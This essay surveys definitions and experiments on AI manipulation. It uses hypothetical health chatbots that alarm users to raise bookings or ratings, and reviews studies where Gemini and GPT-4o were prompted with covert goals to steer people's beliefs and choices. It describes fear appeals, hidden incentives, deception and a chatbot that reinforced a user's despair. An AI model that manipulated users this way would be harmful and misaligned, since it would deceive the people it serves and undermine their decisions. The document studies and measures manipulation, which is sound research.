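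Changing the baseline can reverse the result. Suppose that, without the chatbots, users would read a leaflet that worried exactly the same people as the alarming wording. If the modeller uses the leaflet as the baseline, neither chatbot has an impact incentive on the belief. Chatbot 1 keeps its instrumental control incentive, because the worry still leads to bookings that the plain wording would not. A separate problem is that an ordinary distance function gives the same distance in both directions, so freeing a user from a groundless fear counts as much as creating one.

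### Reward influence incentives

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies systems whose users change their minds about what they want. In its model, a person's *cognitive state* is everything, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, that affects how they would evaluate the system's actions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which scores those actions. The baseline is an *inaction policy*, under which the system does nothing.

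A policy *influences the reward* if it makes some sequences of a person's cognitive states more or less likely than they would be under inaction. An objective creates an *incentive for reward influence* if every optimal policy for that objective does this. Carroll and colleagues show how broad this definition is with the example of a system whose only objective is to behave as randomly as possible. The objective doesn't reward changing anyone, but it still creates an incentive for reward influence if random behaviour happens to shift people's preferences.

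Carroll and colleagues include side effects in their definition because they reject the assumption, behind narrower definitions, that accidental side effects are generally more innocuous than influences that benefit the system. Stability is a formal version of this assumption, but the work that introduced it includes a simulated recommender that lacks this property. Carroll and colleagues conclude that many real settings probably lack it too.

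One of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows how bad a side effect can be. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. If the assistant's objective scores everything by Derek's original preferences, its best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. By his new preferences, each further step scores −10. The change in his preferences is a side effect because it does nothing for the assistant's objective, but it makes the outcome miserable for him.

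Whether the definition covers the chatbots' influence depends on whether a new belief about a symptom counts as a change in the reward function. Carroll and colleagues would prefer not to count changes in preferences that come only from learning something. But they define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method infers from that person's feedback, and current methods do not separate beliefs from preferences. A worried user would probably value the offer of a consultation more than a calm user would. On that basis, and treating the plain wording as inaction, both chatbots have an incentive for reward influence.

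Because the definition of reward influence compares probabilities, it can miss changes that cancel out. For example, a wording might worry 20 users in 100 who would otherwise have stayed calm, and calm 20 who would otherwise have become worried. If the users are alike in all other respects, the probabilities are the same as under inaction, so there is no influence under this definition. An impact incentive can still exist, because Carey's definition compares the two outcomes for each kind of user. In most other cases, the definition of reward influence is more sensitive than Carey's, because any difference in the probabilities is enough.

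A definition this sensitive cannot also determine which influence is wrong. Carroll and colleagues note that influence is the whole point of educational assistants and therapy chatbots, so they propose a separate test, *unambiguous desirability*. A policy passes if it scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person might come to have. This test is so strict that only inaction passes in another of their examples, where an assistant can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob never wants to see conspiracy material, but would always want to see it once converted. Both chatbots would fail for the same reason if calm users resented their alarming wording and worried users were grateful for it.

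### Ashton's two versions of oblique intent

*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* applies two formal accounts of direct intent to the case of the owner who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account, the owner does not intend the passengers' deaths, because minimality excludes them, just as it excluded Alice's car from what Bob intended.

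An earlier account, published by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues in 2015, reaches the same conclusion using a different test. It supposes that a foreseen result can't happen and checks whether the best plan changes. The owner would have no reason to plant the bomb without the payout, but would still plant it if the passengers were sure to survive, so the payout is intended and the deaths are a side effect.

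Ashton adds a definition of oblique intent to both accounts. Let C be a level of confidence between 0 and 1. An agent that directly intends one result obliquely intends a separate outcome if either

P(outcome | action) > C, or P(outcome | action and intended result) > C.

The second condition covers an unreliable bomb. In Ashton's example, the bomb has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, so the probability of the deaths is 0.015 given the action but 1 given that the insurer pays.

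For chatbot 2 and a single user, both probabilities are 0.6, so the chatbot obliquely intends the belief if C is 0.5 but not if C is 0.95. Ashton does not give a value for C, but the courts' standard of virtual certainty implies one close to 1.

The formula doesn't require the action to have made a difference, so the 0.6 includes the 20 users in 100 who would believe that the symptom was dangerous anyway. If 99 users in 100 already held the belief, chatbot 2 would obliquely intend it in all of them without having persuaded anyone. Ashton's less formal definition, in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, avoids this problem because it requires the action or the intended result to cause the side effect.

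That paper's definition of *direct* intent, however, nearly removes the distinction between means and side effects. An agent directly intends a result if it had a choice, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause the result, and aimed at it explicitly or implicitly. The aim is implicit whenever the agent had an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Chatbot 2 could have used the plain wording, so if its model predicts the worry and it can infer when a user is worried, it directly intends that worry. By the same reasoning, the aircraft bomber directly intends the deaths, which Ashton classifies elsewhere in the paper as obliquely intended.

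Ashton defends implicit aims by arguing that courts cannot look inside a defendant's head. Someone who knowingly fires a loaded gun at another person's head can hardly deny wanting to hurt them. This seems a weak reason to apply the rule to software, which investigators can inspect.

Under a test of foresight alone, some people whom nobody wants to punish would also be guilty. Ashton cites an example from the legal scholar J. C. Smith, in which a father throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill. Smith would exclude any result that the person acted to avoid. Ashton notes that such cases border on the doctrine of double effect.

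### "The objective, or the effect": the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not require near certainty. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits companies and other organisations from marketing or using an AI system if three further conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
2. It does so "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
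3. The result causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" in the AI Act's prohibition cover side effects. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025), an intention to distort behaviour is sufficient for the second condition but not necessary. The distortion also need not have happened yet if there is enough evidence that the system can cause it. The guidelines give the example of a well-being chatbot that leads some users to exercise excessively without rest or water. The prohibition applies even if the provider wanted only to promote a healthy lifestyle, provided that serious harm was reasonably likely and the provider had not taken appropriate precautions.

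The European Commission interprets "purposefully" manipulative techniques as those that are designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, or that objectively aim to do so. No human needs to have intended this, since a system may learn such techniques from its training data or because the people who rate its answers approve of them. But if the manipulative behaviour is "merely incidental", the Commission would not class the technique as purposeful, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Whether a side effect counts therefore depends on the provider's conduct as well as on what the system gains.

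The Act concerns what people do, so for the health chatbots the relevant influence is on bookings, and only indirectly on belief. The alarming wording produces 40 extra bookings per 100 users in both cases. Chatbot 1's wording is meant to produce those bookings, whereas chatbot 2's provider could argue that they were incidental. That argument would be harder if the wording were false or misleading, because the Commission classes a technique as deceptive if its objective or effect is to deceive people. The guidelines make an allowance for systems that incidentally produce falsehoods, but not for those deployed in sensitive contexts where serious harm is likely, and health is one of the contexts they list.

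Neither chatbot breaches Article 5(1)(a) unless significant harm is at least reasonably likely, and an unnecessary consultation might not count as significant harm. The Commission also wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act can include side effects without becoming too broad because its other conditions exclude most ordinary influence.

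Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed a stricter test of purpose in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which commented on the European Parliament's draft. That draft also contained the phrase "purposefully manipulative", and they proposed to identify such techniques by incentive, intent and covertness. They held that a system aims at an outcome only if the outcome is advantageous to it. Chatbot 2 gains nothing from its influence on belief, so that influence would not be purposeful. Franklin and colleagues said a test of intent would separate systematic manipulation from manipulation that happens by chance. Chatbot 2's influence fits neither description well, because it fails the test of intent but happens in every batch of users.

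They also wanted the prohibition to cover changes in preferences, which may affect behaviour only much later. Article 5(1)(a) refers only to behaviour, although the Commission interprets impaired decision-making to include interference with how people form opinions and beliefs.

### Aims, recklessness and indifference

Neither Carey nor Carroll and colleagues claim that every influence they count is manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what "manipulation" means. Robert Noggle, in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), treats it as an attempt to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideals the manipulator thinks should govern them. A side effect is not an attempt, so on this account chatbot 2 does not manipulate its users' beliefs. Even chatbot 1 may not, because it might have no view about what a user ought to believe.

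Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. They too require intention. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, broadly adopts their account and lists three components: an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to do so, and deniability.

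One of Krook's cases shows how hard the first component is to satisfy. According to press reports from March 2023, a Belgian man took his own life after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot that had reinforced his despair. Krook calls this almost a textbook example of AI manipulation, but accepts that it may be impossible to prove that an AI system has criminal intent. Krook also argues that companies profit from keeping users engaged. If engagement was this chatbot's objective, the man's attachment to it could have been a means. His death ended the engagement, so a causal test would then class it as a side effect rather than a means.

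Marcia Baron argues in *The Mens Rea and Moral Status of Manipulation* (2014) that a manipulator must aim to get someone to do something, but can be merely reckless about how to achieve it. On this view, people can manipulate others without seeing their own behaviour as manipulative. Michael Klenk's definition in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2021) replaces recklessness with indifference. He argues that a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether the method used reveals to that person any reasons they have for doing so.

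Klenk's condition suits trained systems well, because a system can be indifferent to people's reasons without having any view about them. If training selects a wording purely because it raises a score, the selection doesn't depend on whether the wording gives users good reasons. Baron's condition is harder to apply to these systems, because recklessness in the legal sense involves awareness of a risk. Many systems may lack that awareness, though their developers often have it.

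Both accounts still require an aim, so they relax the distinction between means and side effects but keep it. Chatbot 2 aims at good ratings and is indifferent to whether vivid wording gives users any reason to rate it well. On Klenk's account, it therefore manipulates users into giving good ratings, but it does not manipulate them into worrying, because the worry is only a by-product. Neither Baron nor Klenk would count the system that only tries to behave randomly as manipulative, because it has no aim concerning people.

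### The verdicts compared

The table shows whether the influence on users' beliefs counts as manipulation under each definition, assuming that the plain wording is the baseline and that each system's model predicts the worry.

| Definition | Chatbot 1 (bookings) | Chatbot 2 (good ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control incentive | yes | no |
| Impact incentive | yes | yes |
| Incentive for reward influence | yes, if beliefs count | yes, if beliefs count |
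| Direct intent with an implicit aim | yes | yes, if it can infer the worry |
| Oblique intent, C near 1 | already directly intended | not for one user; yes for at least one of many |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | if the other conditions hold | the same, but "incidental" is a partial defence |
| Noggle | only if it has a standard for belief | no |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | if hidden and intentional | no |
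| Baron | if reckless about the method | only as a by-product of seeking ratings |
| Klenk | if indifferent to users' reasons | only as a by-product of seeking ratings |

The broader definitions protect chatbot 2's users as well as chatbot 1's. Some are also easier to enforce, because a regulator applying a test of effects, such as oblique intent, doesn't have to establish exactly what the system was pursuing. This helps considerably when companies keep their training objectives secret.

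However, definitions that count side effects make it harder to tell manipulation from ordinary influence. Suppose an app that earns points only for accurate weather forecasts predicts a severe storm, and some users become anxious. Compared with an app that gives no forecast, it has an impact incentive on their anxiety, and probably an incentive for reward influence too, yet few people would call the forecast manipulative. A definition based on instrumental control incentives excludes this case, because the users' anxiety doesn't make the forecast more accurate. But that definition would include the mathematics tutor described earlier, which changes its pupils' beliefs as a means to its goal and does nothing wrong.

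A broad definition therefore needs a further test, such as significant harm in the AI Act or unambiguous desirability in the work of Carroll and colleagues, and most cases then depend on that test. This seems reasonable in a law meant to prevent serious injury, because victims of a harmful side effect are no better off when the system gains nothing from it. The threshold of significant harm also keeps the law from applying to the weather app.

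The narrower definitions are still useful in practice because they help to identify which remedy will work. Chatbot 2's developers could replace the alarming wording with the friendly wording without lowering its ratings, and further training would not favor making users worry again. If chatbot 1's developers did the same, bookings would fall unless something else, such as a voucher, made up for the lost worry. Further training for bookings would then tend to restore the alarming wording or produce another way of frightening people.

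## Why can experiments that measure effects not tell the two apart?

To choose the right remedy for a chatbot that makes people worry, its developers need to know whether the worry is a means to the chatbot's objective or a side effect. They could run an *effect-based experiment*, in which researchers expose some participants to a system and compare how they and a control group change. This can show that a system influences people, and how strongly. It can't show whether the influence helps the system reach its objective, because the participants' responses don't contain that information.

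### The same results from different objectives

Suppose a researcher randomly gives each user of a health chatbot either the plain or the alarming wording. The researcher then records whether the user believes the symptom is dangerous, books a consultation and gives a good rating. The expected results per 100 users are as follows.

| What the user does | Plain wording | Alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
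| Believes, books and gives a good rating | 4 | 36 |
| Believes and books, but gives no good rating | 16 | 24 |
| Gives a good rating, but neither believes nor books | 16 | 24 |
| None of these | 64 | 16 |

These numbers hold for both chatbots, because the causal model's rules for belief, booking and rating do not depend on which outcome earns the points. The two models differ only in which outcome is the utility node, and changing that node does not affect the user.

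No analysis of the results can therefore separate the chatbots. Suppose a method turns results into a verdict of "means" or "side effect", and returns "means" for chatbot 1 with probability q. It also returns "means" for chatbot 2 with probability q, because results from the two chatbots have the same probabilities. The correct verdict is "means" for chatbot 1 and "side effect" for chatbot 2, so the method is wrong about chatbot 1 with probability 1 − q and about chatbot 2 with probability q. These error rates always add up to 1, so a method that is right about chatbot 1 in 95 per cent of experiments is wrong about chatbot 2 in 95 per cent of them. Statisticians call a quantity like this *unidentified*, because different values of it predict the same data.

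Adding participants doesn't help tell the two chatbots apart. The margin of error on the estimated rise in belief shrinks from about 12 percentage points with 100 users per wording to about 1 point with 10,000, but the estimate converges to a rise of 40 points for both chatbots.

More detailed measurements would not tell the two chatbots apart either, because both write the same words. The researcher could record users' pulse rates, ask how frightened they feel or contact them again a month later, but users would react to the wording in the same way whichever outcome earned the points. Reading the conversations would also show no difference.

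The argument depends on the chatbots behaving alike, and they might not if they could recognise different types of user. Chatbot 1 might then use its alarming wording only with the 40 users in 100 whose belief depends on it, and chatbot 2 only with the 40 whose rating depends on it. Belief would rise by 40 points with chatbot 1 and 16 with chatbot 2, while ratings would rise by 16 points with chatbot 1 and 40 with chatbot 2. A researcher could reasonably guess the objectives from this pattern. However, the pattern comes from which users each chatbot alarms, so an experiment that assigns the wording at random removes it.

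The argument also assumes that users do not know what earns the points. People who learn that a chatbot is trying to sell them something may well trust it less.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in an effect-based experiment on manipulation (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). The experiment had nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India).

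Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated their support for a proposal. In the finance studies, they divided a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one, and in the health studies, they chose between two fictitious supplements. About a third then read flip cards that presented one side more favourably than the other. The rest discussed the subject with Gemini for at least five exchanges.

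The model had a covert goal in every conversation, such as persuading the participant to oppose the policy. Under *explicit steering*, its instructions also required it to use particular manipulative techniques. Under *non-explicit steering*, the instructions did not mention such techniques and prohibited it from inventing misinformation or deceiving the participant.

Afterwards the participants gave their opinion again. Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as "strengthened" if someone who began neutral or on the favoured side moved at least half the remaining distance to the favoured end of the scale. They counted it as "flipped" if someone who began on the other side crossed the midpoint.

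Participants also faced two choices that seemed to have real consequences. One was whether to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial or health adviser. The other was whether to donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, invest an extra bonus according to their chosen strategy, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The researchers explained at the end that the campaign groups, investments and supplements did not exist.

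The table gives the odds of each outcome after a conversation with Gemini, divided by the odds after reading the flip cards. A ratio of 1 means the odds were the same after both. A dagger marks ratios whose 95 per cent confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Explicit | 1.46† | 4.76† | 1.04 |
| Belief strengthened | Non-explicit | 1.39† | 3.53† | 0.73† |
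| Belief flipped | Explicit | 2.10† | 3.44† | 1.42† |
| Belief flipped | Non-explicit | 1.83† | 3.05† | 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | Explicit | 1.34† | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Commitment in principle | Non-explicit | 1.25† | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52† | 1.16 |
| Commitment of money | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38† | 1.02 |

The largest effects were in finance. Among participants who began neutral or on the favoured side, 49 per cent strengthened their belief after explicit steering, compared with 17 per cent after the flip cards. In health, non-explicit steering strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may have made it less engaging, and participants rated it as more repetitive and less helpful there. The health cards also looked like reviews by a focus group and were unusually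 persuasive, so the model was compared against a higher baseline.

Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to commit themselves or their money, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

Akbulut and colleagues also used another language model to check the model's replies for eight types of "manipulative cues", including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency, but only in the policy conversations. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. These rates are approximate, because the judging model agreed with experts on 95 per cent of clear examples but with human raters on only 57 per cent of a set chosen to include difficult cases.

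More cues did not reliably produce more influence. In the policy conversations, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two kinds of steering. Across all three subjects, only 3 of 12 comparisons showed a significant difference.

Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. No individual cue was significantly associated with what participants did. These are correlations, so they do not prove that appealing to fear backfires. The model may have appealed to fear mainly with participants who were already resisting.

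### A goal supplied by the prompt

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". The word "deliberately" makes this definition at least partly about intent, but none of their measures concerns intent. The cue counts describe what the model wrote, and the other measures how participants changed. They call their measure of change "persuasive efficacy" because legitimate arguments may have caused some of the change.

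Chatbots 1 and 2 would get identical scores on everything Akbulut and colleagues measured. A judge that classed the alarming wording as an appeal to fear would do so for both, and participants would change by the same amount with either one.

The researchers gave the model a covert goal under both kinds of steering, so they knew before the first conversation which change in belief it was supposed to produce. If the model followed its instructions, it was pursuing that change as an end, and direct intent covers ends as well as means. This inference relies on the model's instructions and doesn't use the odds ratios.

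In the policy results, the odds ratios alone do not show which outcome the model was pursuing. Gemini's instructions were to persuade participants to support or oppose a policy, and the petition appeared only after the conversation. Unless those instructions also mentioned the petition, the extra signatures were a side effect of the persuasion. Yet the odds ratio for signing under explicit steering was 1.34, close to the 1.46 for strengthened belief.

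In non-explicit steering, the researchers told the model to move the participant towards a particular view without revealing that goal, which is a large part of what many people mean by manipulation. The results therefore may not show what the model does of its own accord, although Akbulut and colleagues associate non-explicit steering with the model's "more intrinsic propensity to manipulate". Google DeepMind's announcement, King (2026), *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, also describes a scenario in which the researchers did not tell the model to be manipulative.

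In a supplementary test, Akbulut and colleagues had other language models play the participants and added conversations in which Gemini's only task was to help the participant decide. Cues appeared in 1.9 per cent of its replies in those conversations, 22.3 per cent under non-explicit steering and 64.5 per cent under explicit steering. Having a side to argue for was therefore enough to raise the rate almost twelvefold. The experiment with people has no equivalent comparison, because its control group read cards. Its results combine the effect of the covert goal with the effect of having a conversation, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that discussion may have helped participants in the finance studies to engage with the details.

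### Comparing hidden goals

Other researchers have used a control group that talks to the same model without a covert goal. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, assigned 233 people to one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated all four before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

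A neutral version tried to help the user. A manipulative version had instructions to promote one of the harmful options. Its prompt set a reward of 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third version had the same points and a list of psychological strategies.

In the financial scenarios, participants switched to a harmful option in 61.4 per cent of cases with the manipulative version, 59.6 per cent with the version that also had strategies, and 28.3 per cent with the neutral version. (The abstract gives 62.3 per cent for the manipulative version and 35.8 per cent for the neutral one.) In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3, 41.5 and 12.8 per cent.

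Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, since adding the strategies made little difference to how often people switched. But the experiment doesn't quite isolate the objective. The prompt for the manipulative version also gave it a fairly sophisticated method of manipulation, by telling it to reason about the user's beliefs and emotions and the vulnerabilities that go with their personality.

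The neutral control group is still an important improvement on flip cards. Because Sabour and colleagues assigned the versions at random, the differences between the groups must come from the instructions rather than from chatting to a language model. But these differences don't show that the influence was a means to the added objective, because adding an objective can also produce influence as a side effect.

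An objective can cause influence that is not a means to it, as the health chatbots show. Suppose a neutral chatbot used the plain wording. Giving it points for either bookings or good ratings would make it switch to the alarming wording and worry more users, but the users' belief would be a means only if the points were for bookings. Comparing a system that has an objective with one that has none therefore detects something closer to an impact incentive, which also covers side effects.

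In the financial scenarios tested by Sabour and colleagues, 86.8 per cent of participants found the manipulative version helpful. It may have made a show of being helpful because people follow advice from someone they trust, or GPT-4o may make that impression whatever its goal, since 97.5 per cent found the neutral version helpful. The percentages do not show whether the good impression was a means or a side effect.

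A more recent experiment varies the model's goal but keeps the instructions about tactics the same. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some of the model's prompts contained a harmful hidden incentive, such as making users dependent on the chatbot or getting them to spend more. Others contained a prosocial incentive instead, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping, but gave the same instructions for steering the user covertly. Control groups talked to a neutral assistant. Before and after the conversation, each participant rated a relevant statement, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes".

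The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high with the harmful incentives (odds ratio 2.01). The harmful and prosocial prompts had the same instructions about tactics, so comparing them can show that the content of a goal affects the direction in which people move. This comparison is cleaner than one between a manipulative prompt and a neutral one.

Shen and colleagues' experiment compares good and bad goals rather than means and side effects. The model was supposed to steer the user in both cases. To study a side effect, they would have needed another group, whose chatbot had a goal that the measured belief did not help achieve. For instance, they could have told it to earn good ratings and then checked whether its users became keener on risky investments. But they would have known that this was a side effect only because they had written the prompt. If the two chatbots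 had written the same things, they could not have worked out from the changes in belief alone which group was which.

In practice, the objective can be hard to recover even when it leaves traces in the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, adapted Shen and colleagues' chatbot to test an interface that warns users about manipulation. They first tried to identify the chatbot's tactics and incentives from the text alone, with the help of lists of 17 possible tactics and 5 possible incentives. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately. A language model's labels hardly matched theirs, with agreement scores between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Smith and colleagues therefore had the chatbot write down a plan before each reply, and the interface used this plan for its warnings instead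 of the text.

Among 488 participants, those without the warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and those with them moved only 3.3 points, a reduction of 78 per cent. People evidently react differently when they learn about a chatbot's incentives and tactics, so the assumption that users are unaware of the objective matters. The warnings described both, so the experiment does not show how much of the reduction came from knowing the incentives.

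### What effect-based experiments are good for

Researchers who run these experiments could reply that they did not set out to distinguish means from side effects. Akbulut and colleagues want to know whether a model can change people's minds and behaviour, and whether it does so in ways that might harm them. The harm is the same whether or not the chatbot gained from it. Carroll and colleagues note that a definition of manipulation centred on its impact on people would not emphasise incentives. The EU's AI Act also gives regulators a reason to measure effects directly, because it covers distortion of behaviour as either an objective or an effect.

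The reply is even stronger for deliberate misuse. When a fraudster supplies the goal, an experiment only needs to measure how well the model carries it out, and a prompt with a covert goal is a sensible way to do that. King explains that Google DeepMind simulated misuse by explicitly prompting the model to manipulate people, to demonstrate its general capabilities. The company has also added an exploratory "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, to track models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour and cause severe harm.

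Effect-based experiments also have advantages over looking for suspicious language. Shen and colleagues tried nine scores from existing tools for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion. Only one was significantly correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and that correlation was just 0.14. Together with Google DeepMind's finding about cues, this suggests that a company can't estimate harm by counting manipulative phrases.

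These experiments provide part of the evidence a causal definition needs, because they can show that the system's action affects the person. If the alarming wording changed nobody's belief, then in a model of the world, changing beliefs could not be the means by which the system earned its points. To establish that nobody's belief changed, the researcher would need to check more than the average, since opposite changes can cancel out.

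Existing experiments may well underestimate the harm. Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes subjects for ethical reasons and measured beliefs only right after the conversation. Google DeepMind's participants risked at most a small bonus. Larger and longer studies could address some of these limits.

Measuring effects would not reveal the objective of a commercial system if nobody has disclosed it. An outside researcher could measure how many users a chatbot worries and how many of them then book, but would have no prompt that states its objective. Even the company might know only that it had trained the chatbot to increase bookings, without having told it to frighten anyone. Knowing that objective would help, because mediation analysis can then estimate how much of the increase in bookings comes through the belief that worried users.

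## Can path-specific causal analysis tell them apart?

An analyst who knows how a chatbot earns points can split the gain from the alarming wording into a part that comes through users' beliefs and a part that doesn't. This is called *mediation analysis*, and Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) gives its standard definitions. The split distinguishes chatbot 1 from chatbot 2 and shows whether, and how much, an influence contributes. Estimating the split from data is harder because it depends on what the same user would have done after two different wordings.

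### Splitting the gain

The *total effect* of the alarming wording on a chatbot's utility U is what a simple randomised experiment measures:

total effect = E[U(alarming)] − E[U(plain)].

The *direct effect* is the gain that would remain if every user kept the belief that the plain wording would have given them:

direct effect = E[U(alarming; belief←plain)] − E[U(plain)].

The *mediated effect* leaves the plain wording in place and changes only the belief:

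mediated effect = E[U(plain; belief←alarming)] − E[U(plain)].

This is 0.4 for chatbot 1 and zero for chatbot 2, based on the averages given earlier. The table adds a version of chatbot 3 that earns half a point each for a booking and a good rating.

| | Total effect | Through belief | Not through belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot 1 (bookings) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Chatbot 2 (good ratings) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
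| Chatbot 3 (half for each) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

We can distinguish influence as a means from influence as a side effect by measuring the mediated effect on the objective, which is the part of an action's effect on the objective that passes through the influence. This effect comes in degrees, unlike the yes-or-no tests of intent.

The two parts do not always add up to the whole effect. An instrumental control incentive depends on a slightly different comparison, which keeps the alarming wording and removes the changed belief. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, call this version the "total" indirect effect and Pearl's version the "pure" one. The two differ for chatbot 4, which earns 1 point if the user books or gives a good rating. With the original mix of users, supplying the belief after the plain wording raises its average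 score from 0.36 to 0.68, a gain of 0.32. Removing the belief after the alarming wording lowers the average from 0.84 to 0.68, a loss of only 0.16, because many worried users give a good rating, which earns the point whether or not they book. Both numbers are correct, so an analyst should report both.

Pearl defined effects this way for a practical reason. A drug company that wants to eliminate a headache caused by its drug needs to know whether the drug would still work without the headache. Holding every patient's headache or aspirin intake at one fixed level would not answer this, since both vary between patients for other reasons. A developer who wants to stop a chatbot from worrying people has the same problem, and the direct effect predicts how many points the chatbot would keep if the worrying stopped.

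A *path-specific effect* extends the idea to any chosen set of causal paths. Along the chosen paths, each variable responds as if the chatbot had used the alarming wording. Everywhere else, variables respond as if it had used the plain wording. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in average utility, and the mediated effect is the special case in which the analyst chooses every path through belief. (Path-specific objectives, which train a system to ignore what it gains along certain paths, use the same construction.)

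### How the wording changed users, and how it earned points

Researchers use mediation analysis in experiments on AI and people, but mostly to explain how a system changed its users. The outcome in such a study is something the user does or believes, whereas an analysis meant to separate means from side effects has to use the system's objective as the outcome.

For example, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) compared five kinds of manipulative chatbot farewell with a control condition and tested whether anger, curiosity, guilt or enjoyment explained why users kept talking. Anger consistently helped to explain how many messages and words they sent, but not how long they stayed. The researchers concluded that anger and curiosity, rather than enjoyment, appeared to drive the extra engagement. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) similarly splits the differences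 in outcome between its experimental conditions into a part that passes through eleven persuasion strategies and a remainder.

A path-specific analysis of either health chatbot would find that all the extra bookings come through the belief that the symptom is dangerous. Because chatbot 1's objective is bookings, this result also explains how the wording raised its objective. The result is equally true for chatbot 2 but has no bearing on that chatbot's objective.

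Mediation analysis would also give identical results for the companion chatbot's angry users whether their anger was a means or a side effect. The anger would be a means if the developers had trained the chatbot to increase the number of messages, and a side effect if neither the anger nor the messages it provoked contributed to the objective.

### What the analyst needs

To answer the question about the objective, an analyst needs a record of the points from each conversation and a measure of what each user believed. A company usually has the points in its logs, but outside researchers often do not. Beliefs are harder for everyone to measure, because few users state them unprompted and asking them whether a symptom is dangerous may itself worry them.

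With both records, the analyst can estimate the missing average in the mediated effect:

E[U(plain; belief←alarming)] = Σ E[U | plain, belief] × P(belief | alarming),

where the sum covers both possible beliefs. The earlier randomised experiment supplies all the numbers. After the plain wording, every worried user books and no calm user does, and 60 per cent of users are worried after the alarming wording. For chatbot 1 the formula therefore gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.6. After the plain wording, 20 per cent of worried users and 20 per cent of calm users give a good rating, so for chatbot 2 it gives 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Subtracting the plain wording's average of 0.2 gives the correct mediated effects, 0.4 and zero. The data that could not separate the chatbots can do so once the analyst knows which column is the objective.

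The formula is valid only if, among other conditions, nothing unmeasured affects both the belief and the points. Suppose, contrary to the original example, that the users whose belief depends on the wording were exactly those whose rating depends on it, and that the other types matched in the same way. After the plain wording, all worried users would then give a good rating and no calm users would. The formula would give chatbot 2 a mediated effect of 0.4, the same as chatbot 1, although changing a user's belief would still not affect the rating. Randomising the wording doesn't prevent this error, because the belief isn't randomised.

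*Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, acknowledges this limit. It randomized the AI's prompts but only measured, and did not randomize, the persuasive strategies the AI then used. It describes its results as consistent with mediation, not as a demonstration of it. One result also shows why "the share that was mediated" can be misleading. A prompt called No Facts had a total effect of −8.1 compared with the standard prompt, but an estimated direct effect of +7.9, so the effects through the strategies summed to about −16, roughly twice the total effect.

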